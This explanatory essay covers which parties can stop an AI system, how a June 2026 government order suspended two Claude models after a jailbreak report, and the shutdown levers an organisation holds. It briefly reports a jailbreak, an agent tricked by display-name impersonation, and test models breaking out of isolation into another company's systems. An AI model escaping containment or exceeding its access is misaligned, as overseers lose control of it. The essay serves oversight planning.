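# Who can switch off an AI system: the separate powers of owners, vendors, cloud providers and governments

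## The power to stop a system and the power to keep it running

Stop authority over an AI system is the power to end or restrict its use. An organisation that relies on an AI model usually gives this power to one person, the named owner, who is formally responsible for the system. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), explains that the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build in a "stop" button or something similar. The Act also requires an organisation using such a system to suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

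The named owner is rarely the only one who can switch the system off. Many organisations buy access to a model that its developer runs. The developer often rents computers from another company, and governments can give orders to all of them. People often call the power to shut down an AI system a "kill switch". Perez objects that the phrase describes a device, when most of the difficulty lies in deciding who may stop what, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop fails or comes too late.

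### One request, from screen to chip

Suppose an employee of an insurance company pastes a customer's letter into a claims tool and asks for a draft reply. The tool is ordinary software that the insurer wrote or bought. It adds standing instructions to the letter and sends both to an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program use another's service. The request includes a key, in effect a long password, that identifies the insurer's account. The vendor, which developed the model and sells access to it, checks the key and the account's limits. It may also screen the request with a classifier, a smaller program that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden kinds.

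Then the request reaches the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. Running it to produce an answer is called inference. For the most advanced models, inference requires specialised chips, which are housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that AI developers often rent this computing power because the buildings and chips cost a great deal up front and a large operator can run them more cheaply. The cloud provider is the company whose data centres run the model, and it may also resell access to the model. Some vendors run their own data centres and so are also the cloud provider.

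The insurer receives only text. If the employee had also asked the tool to send the reply, the model would have produced a request to send an email, and nothing would have happened until a program with access to the insurer's mail account carried out that request. I think Perez is right to emphasize this distinction, because the program is conventional software that the insurer can halt by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

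*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Perez puts a lot of weight on this distinction, because the program is conventional software, and the insurer can halt it by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces."*

### Four layers

Four parties have stop authority over that request, and each counts as a layer.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, here the insurer. It controls the claims tool, its employees' accounts, the key and the list of things the tool may do unattended. The vendor controls the weights and decides which accounts may call the model. The cloud provider controls the machines and can restrict a customer's computing or cut it off, a capacity that Heim and colleagues call enforcement. A government controls the law but usually none of this equipment, so it stops a system by ordering one of the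 other three to act.

Perez divides the physical side more finely, into six sites where someone can halt an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks rather than only answering), though halting it at any one site does not stop everything.

| Site of the halt | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Vendor | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
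| The program's connections to tools | Deployer | The program may retry or find another channel |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud provider | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Vendor | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run |
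| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Outside effects remain, and the logs may be damaged |

If a vendor rents the servers that run its model, the cloud provider can also stop them, so the fourth row often contains two names.

### Right, means and readiness

Authority to stop an AI system combines the right to order a stop, the technical means to carry it out, and the readiness to do so in time. People often have one without the others. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who is willing to stop it but has no account and no button to press. A regulator may have the right to order a stop but no access to the machines. In one documented case, a stranger had only the means. He changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut itself down, which it did.

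Readiness is the easiest part to overlook, because an organisation chart doesn't show it. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone could use. Trained people also fail to act. Pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of these cases.

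An organisation can decide in advance who may shut a system down. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical vendor whose model starts misbehaving overnight. By five in the morning the security team has worked out that something is badly wrong, and the chief executive is asleep. The team lead consults a written playbook and shuts the model down without waking anyone, because the playbook already gives permission.

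Some evidence suggests that when nobody stops an AI system, legal authority is missing more often than readiness or technology. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and kept 1,213. In 972 of these, nobody stopped the system. A stop was available but went unused in 340 cases, which is roughly a failure of readiness. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or compel its use. In the remaining 126, the technology did not yet exist.

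I would not lean hard on the 506, to borrow a phrase, is the wrong register here;

*Correction: please delete the unfinished line above, which begins "I would not lean hard"; the text resumes here.*

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar fabricated content as legal gaps, reasoning that the law lacked a duty and a remedy. A reader who thinks such content is technically hard to screen would reclassify many of those cases as technical gaps. Agentic systems show the opposite balance, with the technology missing in 30 of 35 cases, but only six of those 30 were software agents and most of the others were vehicles or robots.

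### The forms a stop can take

A vendor can stop some uses of an AI system without turning it off. O'Brien and colleagues describe limits on who can use the system, how often they can use it, what it can do and what it may be used for, with full shutdown as the last resort.

Throttling caps the number of requests in a given period. For an insurer that handles thousands of letters a day, a low enough cap is close to a shutdown. Blocking cuts off particular users or groups. A vendor can also cut off everyone except a list of essential customers, such as emergency services.

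Disabling a function removes part of what a service does but leaves the service running. *Personal digital sovereignty* (Rašić, 2026) reports that since June 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has switched from the model Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 whenever a classifier flags a message as about cybersecurity. The tool switched one developer to the older model while they were fixing a bug in their own password manager.

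Suspension withdraws access temporarily or reversibly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes one case, in which Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June 2026 to comply with a US government order. Retirement is a vendor's planned and permanent end of access to a model. The difference matters mostly because a sudden suspension, unlike a planned retirement, leaves no time to test the fallback, meaning the other model, earlier version or manual process that takes over.

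The remaining form is the hardest to notice, because the name stays the same while the model behind it changes. Vendors often offer "pinned" versions, which signal that an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) will keep serving the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. The test sends a single letter, asks for a single token (a word or piece of a word) in return, and compares the probabilities the model assigned to the candidate tokens with those from earlier runs. At the prices used in the paper, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year.

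The test cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or updated software, and it works only where the provider discloses the probabilities. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the result is little evidence about the closed models that many organisations buy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a test that needs only the returned text. It uses inputs on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change in the model changes which one it returns.

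Some of these changes are accidental. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates drift, where the provider considers the model unchanged, from substitution, where it swaps in another. A provider could have a commercial motive for substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case in which it sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and bills for the advertised one. With both drift and substitution, nobody has ordered a stop, but the named owner is left with a system that is no longer quite the one the organisation tested and approved.

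### Why stopping and keeping available are different problems

The insurer's employee gets a draft reply from the AI system only if the insurer permits the use, the vendor serves the account, the cloud provider runs the machines and no government forbids any of it. Any one of the four can end this use without asking the others, and the effect on the employee is the same. To keep the system running, the vendor and cloud provider must continue their work, while a government only has to leave it alone.

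That holds for a single route, meaning one path by which users reach a capability. Organisations commonly have several, and closing one leaves the others open. The insurer may have a direct account with the vendor, another through a cloud marketplace and an AI feature inside its office software, and some of its staff may use personal accounts on their phones. In August 2026, Popular AI (2026) reported in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that OpenAI planned to stop supplying models directly to the coding platform Cursor that November. Users with their own API keys could still have reached OpenAI's models from inside Cursor, though without some of its convenient features.

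A capability remains available as long as one route is open at every layer, so stopping it completely requires closing every route in at least one layer. An organisation that adds a backup supplier to make a service more reliable therefore also makes it harder to stop, because its named owner has one more route to close.

If the direct account, the marketplace and the office software all depend on one vendor's servers, that vendor can close all three at once. The insurer then has less protection against losing the service than it might expect from having three contracts. An open-weight model may have no such single point of control, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework for this reason, and they note that a vendor also loses control if someone steals the weights.

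When no single party controls every route to an AI system, stopping it completely requires cooperation. Perez cites the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in late 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation from antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers, and a participant later recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything. Perez found no legal instrument that requires the firms sharing an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it.

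### What this means for the named owner

A named owner exercises only the deployer's authority. The owner can stop the insurer from using the model, but cannot keep it available if the vendor retires it, the cloud provider cuts off the vendor or a government forbids its use. A contract may oblige a supplier to give notice or pay compensation, but it does not give the insurer the weights or the chips. The one thing the owner can arrange alone is a fallback, which helps only if it does not depend on the party that has withdrawn.

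The owner also cannot be sure of closing every route to the model. Some routes belong to other people, such as a supplier whose software calls the model on its own account, and some are unknown to the owner. The insurer's owner could order the claims tool off at noon and see it stop within a minute, yet a claims handler could still be pasting customers' letters into the same model on a phone that afternoon. Under the EU AI Act, as Perez reads it, a deployer that discovers a risk must suspend its own use and notify the provider and the authorities, but it gains no power over whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

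## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models, layer by layer

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch both off for every customer worldwide. Government, vendor, cloud provider and deployers all acted on the same models within a few days, so the case shows who could end access and who could preserve it.

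### From release to return

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The Decoder, citing Axios, reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

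Accounts of the Friday differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that there was a "national security threat".

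The letter arrived at 5:21pm. In it, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, the company cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A copy of Anthropic's status notice in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) is timestamped 12:50am on 13 June. If that is universal time, customers got the notice at 8:50pm Eastern, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived.

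Mythos 5 returned first, but only for a limited group. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, all in the US. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers had had access to it for three days before the suspension, which lasted more than eighteen days.

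Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms and promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". For at least one of these outside routes, the delay was at most a matter of hours. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the Japanese reseller got an answer from the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, at 3:50pm Japan time on 1 July (2:50am in Washington). Two other ways of calling Fable 5 through Bedrock still returned errors.

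### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his post, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Amodei declined, and the government "reluctantly" issued the export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

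According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick stressed a different danger in his letter: military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was narrow and its results ordinary. On 12 June the company described it as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Over the next two weeks Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its own small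 Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

This is good evidence about what was in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have got Fable 5 to produce on another codebase. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and it had left the exploit code out of its first statement, perhaps because it had not yet seen everything the government had.

Testimony in July complicates the government's account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. CAISI's researchers later tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were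 extraordinarily strong. Safeguards can be strong overall and still have a flaw, but that assessment fits poorly with talk of a cyber weapon.

It is harder to tell whether Amodei refused to act. Neither of Anthropic's statements addresses this. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release. The two accounts of that Friday may be compatible, if officials spent the morning asking and set a deadline when that failed. By then, neither side had much reason to trust the other. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

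### Who could stop the models, and who could keep them

The government arguably had the legal right to stop the models, though lawyers dispute whether export-control law covers remote use of a model. Its power to stop them came from the threat of prosecution, which one department could make alone. Kessler said that a letter of this kind needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

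On paper, the order did not restrict Americans' access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted them to lose Fable 5 too, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down completely. The earlier demand to take both models down within 90 minutes fits that reading, as does an official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security apparatus. But Sacks said the administration wanted the restriction lifted as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Whatever the intention, the ban reached everyone because Anthropic could not distinguish Americans from other users.

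Anthropic was the only company that could withdraw the models from every route in an evening, directly or by asking its resellers. It had much less power to keep them running. It could perhaps have avoided the order by pulling Fable 5 voluntarily, which would also have ended access, or by fixing the jailbreak. But the eventual fix involved training a new classifier, which takes longer than 90 minutes. The order also took the models away from some of the staff who might have worked on the problem, a side effect Rozenshtein warned about at the time.

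A vendor that had verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, but much of the work of checking nationality would then have fallen to its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that companies might need controls on any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model, if foreign employees or contractors could use it even indirectly. An insurer with one foreign claims handler, for example, would have needed a nationality check in its claims tool.

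The report that set off the order came from Amazon, which supplied chips and data centres to Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models to its own customers. Amazon had also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reported. It is uncertain whether Amazon volunteered its findings. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

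At launch, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within AWS's infrastructure, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for (AWS, 2026). Access through both ended that Friday. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. So AWS was able to cut off access itself, and did so at the vendor's request. It could hardly have kept the models running, since it was reselling someone else's product. Amazon's real influence over the outcome came earlier, when Jassy passed information to people who could give an order.

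Some deployers had already limited access to Fable 5 before it was suspended. By 11 June Microsoft had reportedly restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied Anthropic's requirement that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days so that it could look for misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, offered the model in its programming assistant, Copilot, but left it off for business customers until an administrator enabled it (GitHub, 2026). An administrator who could block Fable 5 on 10 June had no way to restore it on 13 June, during the suspension.

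### What a customer's named owner could do that evening

Suppose the insurer from the previous section had moved its claims tool to Fable 5 on the Wednesday. The tool's named owner would have had no warning. The notices went out on Friday night in America, early Saturday in Europe, and IsDown's copies label the incidents "minor". An owner who had set alerts to ignore minor incidents would not have been alerted.

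Once awake, the owner's first job was to find everything that depended on the model, including features in software that other companies supplied. These did not all fail in the same way:

| Product | What happened to Fable 5 | What the customer was left with |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub suspended it everywhere in the product | Other Claude models, which users could select |
| Notion (workplace software) | Notion disabled it | Custom agents that had used it ran on Opus 4.8 |
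| Netlify's gateway, which passes requests on to models | Requests failed | An error, unless the customer had arranged something else |

Notion kept custom agents working by switching them from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to its notice in IsDown's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). A supplier had therefore chosen the replacement model. An owner who had approved Fable 5 for a task, but never tested Opus 4.8 on it, had to decide whether to let the agent continue. Netlify did not post its notice until 8:25am universal time on Saturday, about eleven hours after Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

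The owner's most useful power was to switch the claims tool to another model. All of Anthropic's other models still worked, and because Fable 5 was only three days old, the insurer could go back to the model it had used on the Monday. If the order had hit a model that the insurer had relied on for a year, the predecessor might no longer have been available, and the prompts and checks built around the newer model would have needed work. Forrester's *Total Recall* recommended keeping an inventory of every workflow tied to a single named model, and setting up fallbacks and testing them in advance.

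The owner could not appeal. Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to apply for any licence, and even a customer whose staff were all American had no separate way to keep its access. A rival American vendor would have been a reasonable fallback that evening, but the same government could restrict that vendor too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

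### What the suspension cost customers

There are few reliable figures on the damage. Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably includes everyone who could have used Fable 5. GitHub apologised for the disruption without estimating how many customers it affected. Netlify's incident record shows a duration of two days and one hour, but the model stayed off for another sixteen days after Netlify closed the incident on 15 June.

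For most businesses the loss was probably modest, since few would have rebuilt an important process around a model in its first three days. Security teams using Mythos 5 had weaker alternatives, because Anthropic rated it above any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The approved American organisations waited two weeks for permission to use it again. Glasswing partners abroad waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June. Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

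Anthropic's own losses from the June shutdown are also unclear. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for them. It reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, which Reuters saw in October, that similar orders could follow and could do "significant reputational harm".

### The terms of the return

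Anthropic got the models back by negotiating. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a report in Fortune (2026). According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

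Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access to the models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers and a significant share of computing power for government research. The dispute over a jailbreak in one model thus ended with a promise of early government access to future models.

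The company also proposed a way to score how serious a jailbreak is, since no agreed standard had existed in June. The score would depend on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models holds up, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. The government has not said how it would have scored that jailbreak.

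### What came back

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the model was unchanged, but Anthropic had trained a new classifier to filter requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also raises more false alarms, which Anthropic acknowledged would affect routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

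That last step varied by route. Vercel, a company whose gateway passes requests to many models, told its customers to list their own fallback models, which the gateway would try in order whenever Anthropic refused a request. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) gives sample code for this. A customer who listed none could get a refusal through Vercel for a request that Opus 4.8 would have answered in Anthropic's own apps.

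An insurer that had tested its claims tool on 10 June could not assume the results still held. Letters about water damage would probably pass through as before, but some debugging requests from the software team that maintained the tool might go to an older model. The hourly one-letter check that Chauvin and colleagues devised would probably have missed the change, because the weights were the same and a single letter would not trigger a cybersecurity filter.

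When Classmethod checked on 1 July, Bedrock offered Fable 5 in five regions, up from two in June, but no longer in Stockholm. An organisation that had set up its access there would have had to reconfigure it.

Subscribers to Anthropic's own apps soon faced another limit, one the government had no part in setting. Their plans included Fable 5 only until 7 July, for up to half of their weekly allowance, and after that they would have to buy credits to use it. Anthropic extended the date to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

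## What the organisation's own owner can stop

During the June suspension, the insurer's owner could do nothing to bring Fable 5 back. The owner can, however, end the insurer's own use of a model without anyone else's permission, and in principle can do so at any hour without telling the vendor. Whether that is possible in practice depends on who is available, who has the passwords and whether anyone has agreed what counts as a reason to stop.

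### Who orders a stop and who carries it out

The owner of the claims tool is probably a manager, perhaps the head of claims, who has the right to stop it but no login for the servers or the vendor's account. The insurer therefore needs both someone with the authority to order a stop and an operator who can carry it out. In a small company one person may do both jobs, but then nobody can stop the tool if that person is ill.

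It helps to have an emergency account whose login stays sealed until someone needs it and whose use alerts the security team. The owner and a deputy should be able to use it by following a page of written instructions. The account is useless if its login sends a code to the phone of an engineer who has left, so it is worth checking what the login depends on.

At night and during absences, the deputy needs the same right to stop the tool as the owner, not just an instruction to ring the owner. The insurer also has to decide what happens when neither answers. One workable rule would let the operator on duty stop the tool alone after ten minutes, with a written promise that nobody will punish an honest false alarm. The hypothetical vendor that O'Brien and colleagues describe had settled this in advance, so its team could shut a model down while the chief executive slept.

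Fewer people should have the right to restart the tool than to stop it. After a mistaken stop, the insurer's staff have to draft by hand for some hours, but a mistaken restart brings back the original problem. This reasoning is weaker if the tool also releases emergency payments, because a stop then hurts customers too. The owner should estimate how much harm an hour without the tool would do and set the thresholds accordingly.

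A threshold has to be something the person on duty can see, such as "two letters to the wrong customer within an hour". "Serious malfunction" is much less useful, because a tired person on a night shift would have to decide what counts as serious.

### Knight Capital: a right to stop, and no rule for using it

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its automated systems ran out of control for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The system was conventional software, not AI. Knight had the right to disconnect it, but nobody did so in time.

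The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. In late July the firm was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, and a technician missed one server. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, and the eighth server still had the Power Peg code. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop and never retested the function.

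When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending new orders for each one without limit. This produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, senior people saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarm and could not block an order.

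Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so it relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

The SEC argued that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and that is hard to dispute. Its order is, however, a regulator's account of a firm it was penalising, and the significance of the 97 emails is easier to see in hindsight. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

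Engineers will usually try to fix a fault, so someone else should track the time and have the authority to disconnect the system while the engineers are still looking for the cause. Even a prompt stop would not have undone the trades Knight had already made, and the insurer cannot recall a letter it has already sent.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Someone who receives an alarm often cannot tell whether it is real. OpenAI published a rule for that situation in August 2026, after models it was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. The rule covers OpenAI's own training and testing, where the company controls the weights and the runs.

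OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine what a model is doing and, where available, its written reasoning. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

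The useful part of OpenAI's rule is that it makes stopping the default. People who still do not know what is wrong after half an hour must stop the system, whereas people at Knight left theirs connected when they did not know what was wrong. An insurer can copy this default without copying the monitors, which OpenAI estimates add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity they watch.

The 30 minutes allowed for acting on an alert is only part of the time it takes to stop a model. OpenAI's target for sending the alert is also 30 minutes, counted from when the monitoring system picks up the activity. If both periods ran their full length, an hour would pass before anyone had to act, and the halt itself would take more time. In *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, the consultant Goryachev (2026) also distinguishes the time to respond from the time to stop a model, and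 suspects that most companies' incident plans record only one of them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives one real measurement of how long stopping took, from before the rule. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 universal time on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. They had fully blocked new runs by the following day. Staff probably spent some of the delay working out what the alert meant, since they connected it to the tests only later.

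OpenAI is building tools that halt every test of a given type at once, and others that end a test if the people paged about it do not respond quickly. The company eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that the company repeated this aim in a letter to two House Democrats on 2 September. For most organisations, automatic stops make sense where harm builds up faster than people can respond, as it did at Knight, but elsewhere they may mostly interrupt legitimate work.

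OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. After the July incident, it paused whole categories of research at once, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. Some of that work was still paused in mid-August. An owner who plans to stop a system for an hour may therefore need much longer to restart it.

### The levers, from narrowest to widest

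The insurer has several ways to stop the claims tool, and each leaves something running.

A feature flag has the narrowest reach. The claims tool checks this setting before it offers to draft a reply, so switching it off removes the button. Drafts already under way may still finish, and a browser tab opened earlier may keep the old setting until it reloads. Other programs can still call the model. The insurer should test that the flag works as labelled on every server, given what happened with a flag at Knight.

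Many companies route their AI requests through an internal gateway, a server that checks each request before passing it to a vendor. A single rule on the gateway can block a model, a vendor or a department. The rule does not affect requests that bypass the gateway, such as those from a script a developer runs at home. Blocking a model can also fail without anyone noticing if the gateway is set to try a fallback whenever the preferred model is unavailable, because it then sends the requests to the fallback.

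Revoking an API key takes effect at the vendor's end, so it stops requests that use that key wherever they come from. Other keys keep working, and a large batch of requests that the insurer submitted earlier may still finish. If several programs share one key, revoking it stops all of them, and an operator who knows this may hesitate. Giving each system its own key takes little effort and removes that reason to hesitate.

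None of these steps takes away an agent's access to other systems. An agent that sends email or changes claim records uses its own credentials, which are passwords or digital tokens that those systems accept. Revoking them stops the agent from acting, even if the model is still producing text. Some tokens stay valid until they expire, perhaps an hour later, unless the operator also ends the open sessions. If an agent is doing damage, the operator should revoke its credentials first, regardless of how the reach of this step compares with that of the others.

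The operator has to find and cancel queued work separately, such as letters due to go out overnight, scheduled reports, and tasks the agent has handed to other programs. Otherwise these may run on schedule without the model, or wait until someone restores access and then all run at once.

Closing the insurer's account with the vendor has the widest reach, because it cuts off every key and user under that account. The vendor's terms determine how quickly this happens and whether the insurer can reverse it. An account through a cloud marketplace stays open, and AI features inside other software remain available. The insurer may also lose the records it needs to find out what happened, so the operator should export them first. Closure is therefore a poor emergency measure, but a reasonable last step once the insurer has decided to leave the vendor for good.

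The insurer could put its thresholds and levers together on one page for whoever is on duty. The figures here are illustrative:

| What the person on duty sees | Who may order the stop | First lever | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters to the wrong customer within an hour | Operator, alone | Revoke the tool's access to email | Cancel queued letters |
| An agent changes a record outside its permitted list | Operator, alone | Revoke the agent's credentials and end its sessions | Block it at the gateway |
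| A key appears on a public website | Security team | Revoke the key | Look for requests the insurer did not make |
| One draft in twenty misstates the policy | Owner or deputy | Switch off the feature flag | Return to drafting by hand |
| An alarm that nobody can explain after 30 minutes | Operator, alone | Block the tool at the gateway | Wake the owner |

### Where the levers do not reach

The insurer's office software may include an AI assistant that the supplier runs on its own account with a model vendor. The insurer has no key to revoke, and the requests go from the supplier's servers, bypassing the insurer's gateway. To turn the assistant off, the insurer usually has to rely on an administrator's setting, if the supplier offers one, like the switch GitHub gave its business customers for Fable 5. The operator needs to know where that setting is and whether it covers every AI feature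 in the product or only the visible assistant. If there is no such setting, the insurer can block the whole product, but it would also lose the product's documents and calendars.

Goryachev recommends settling who has the authority to make each shutdown decision before signing a supplier's contract. This is sensible, since a buyer has more influence before signing than during an incident.

Unregistered accounts are harder to stop. A claims handler who pastes letters into a chatbot on a personal phone uses neither the insurer's key nor its network. The insurer can forbid this but has no technical way to prevent it. At best, it can make such use less likely and easier to discover by providing an approved tool and asking staff to report what they use. Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* (2026) reports that a third of organisations do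 not require employees to disclose AI use, according to a survey of 681 European professionals.

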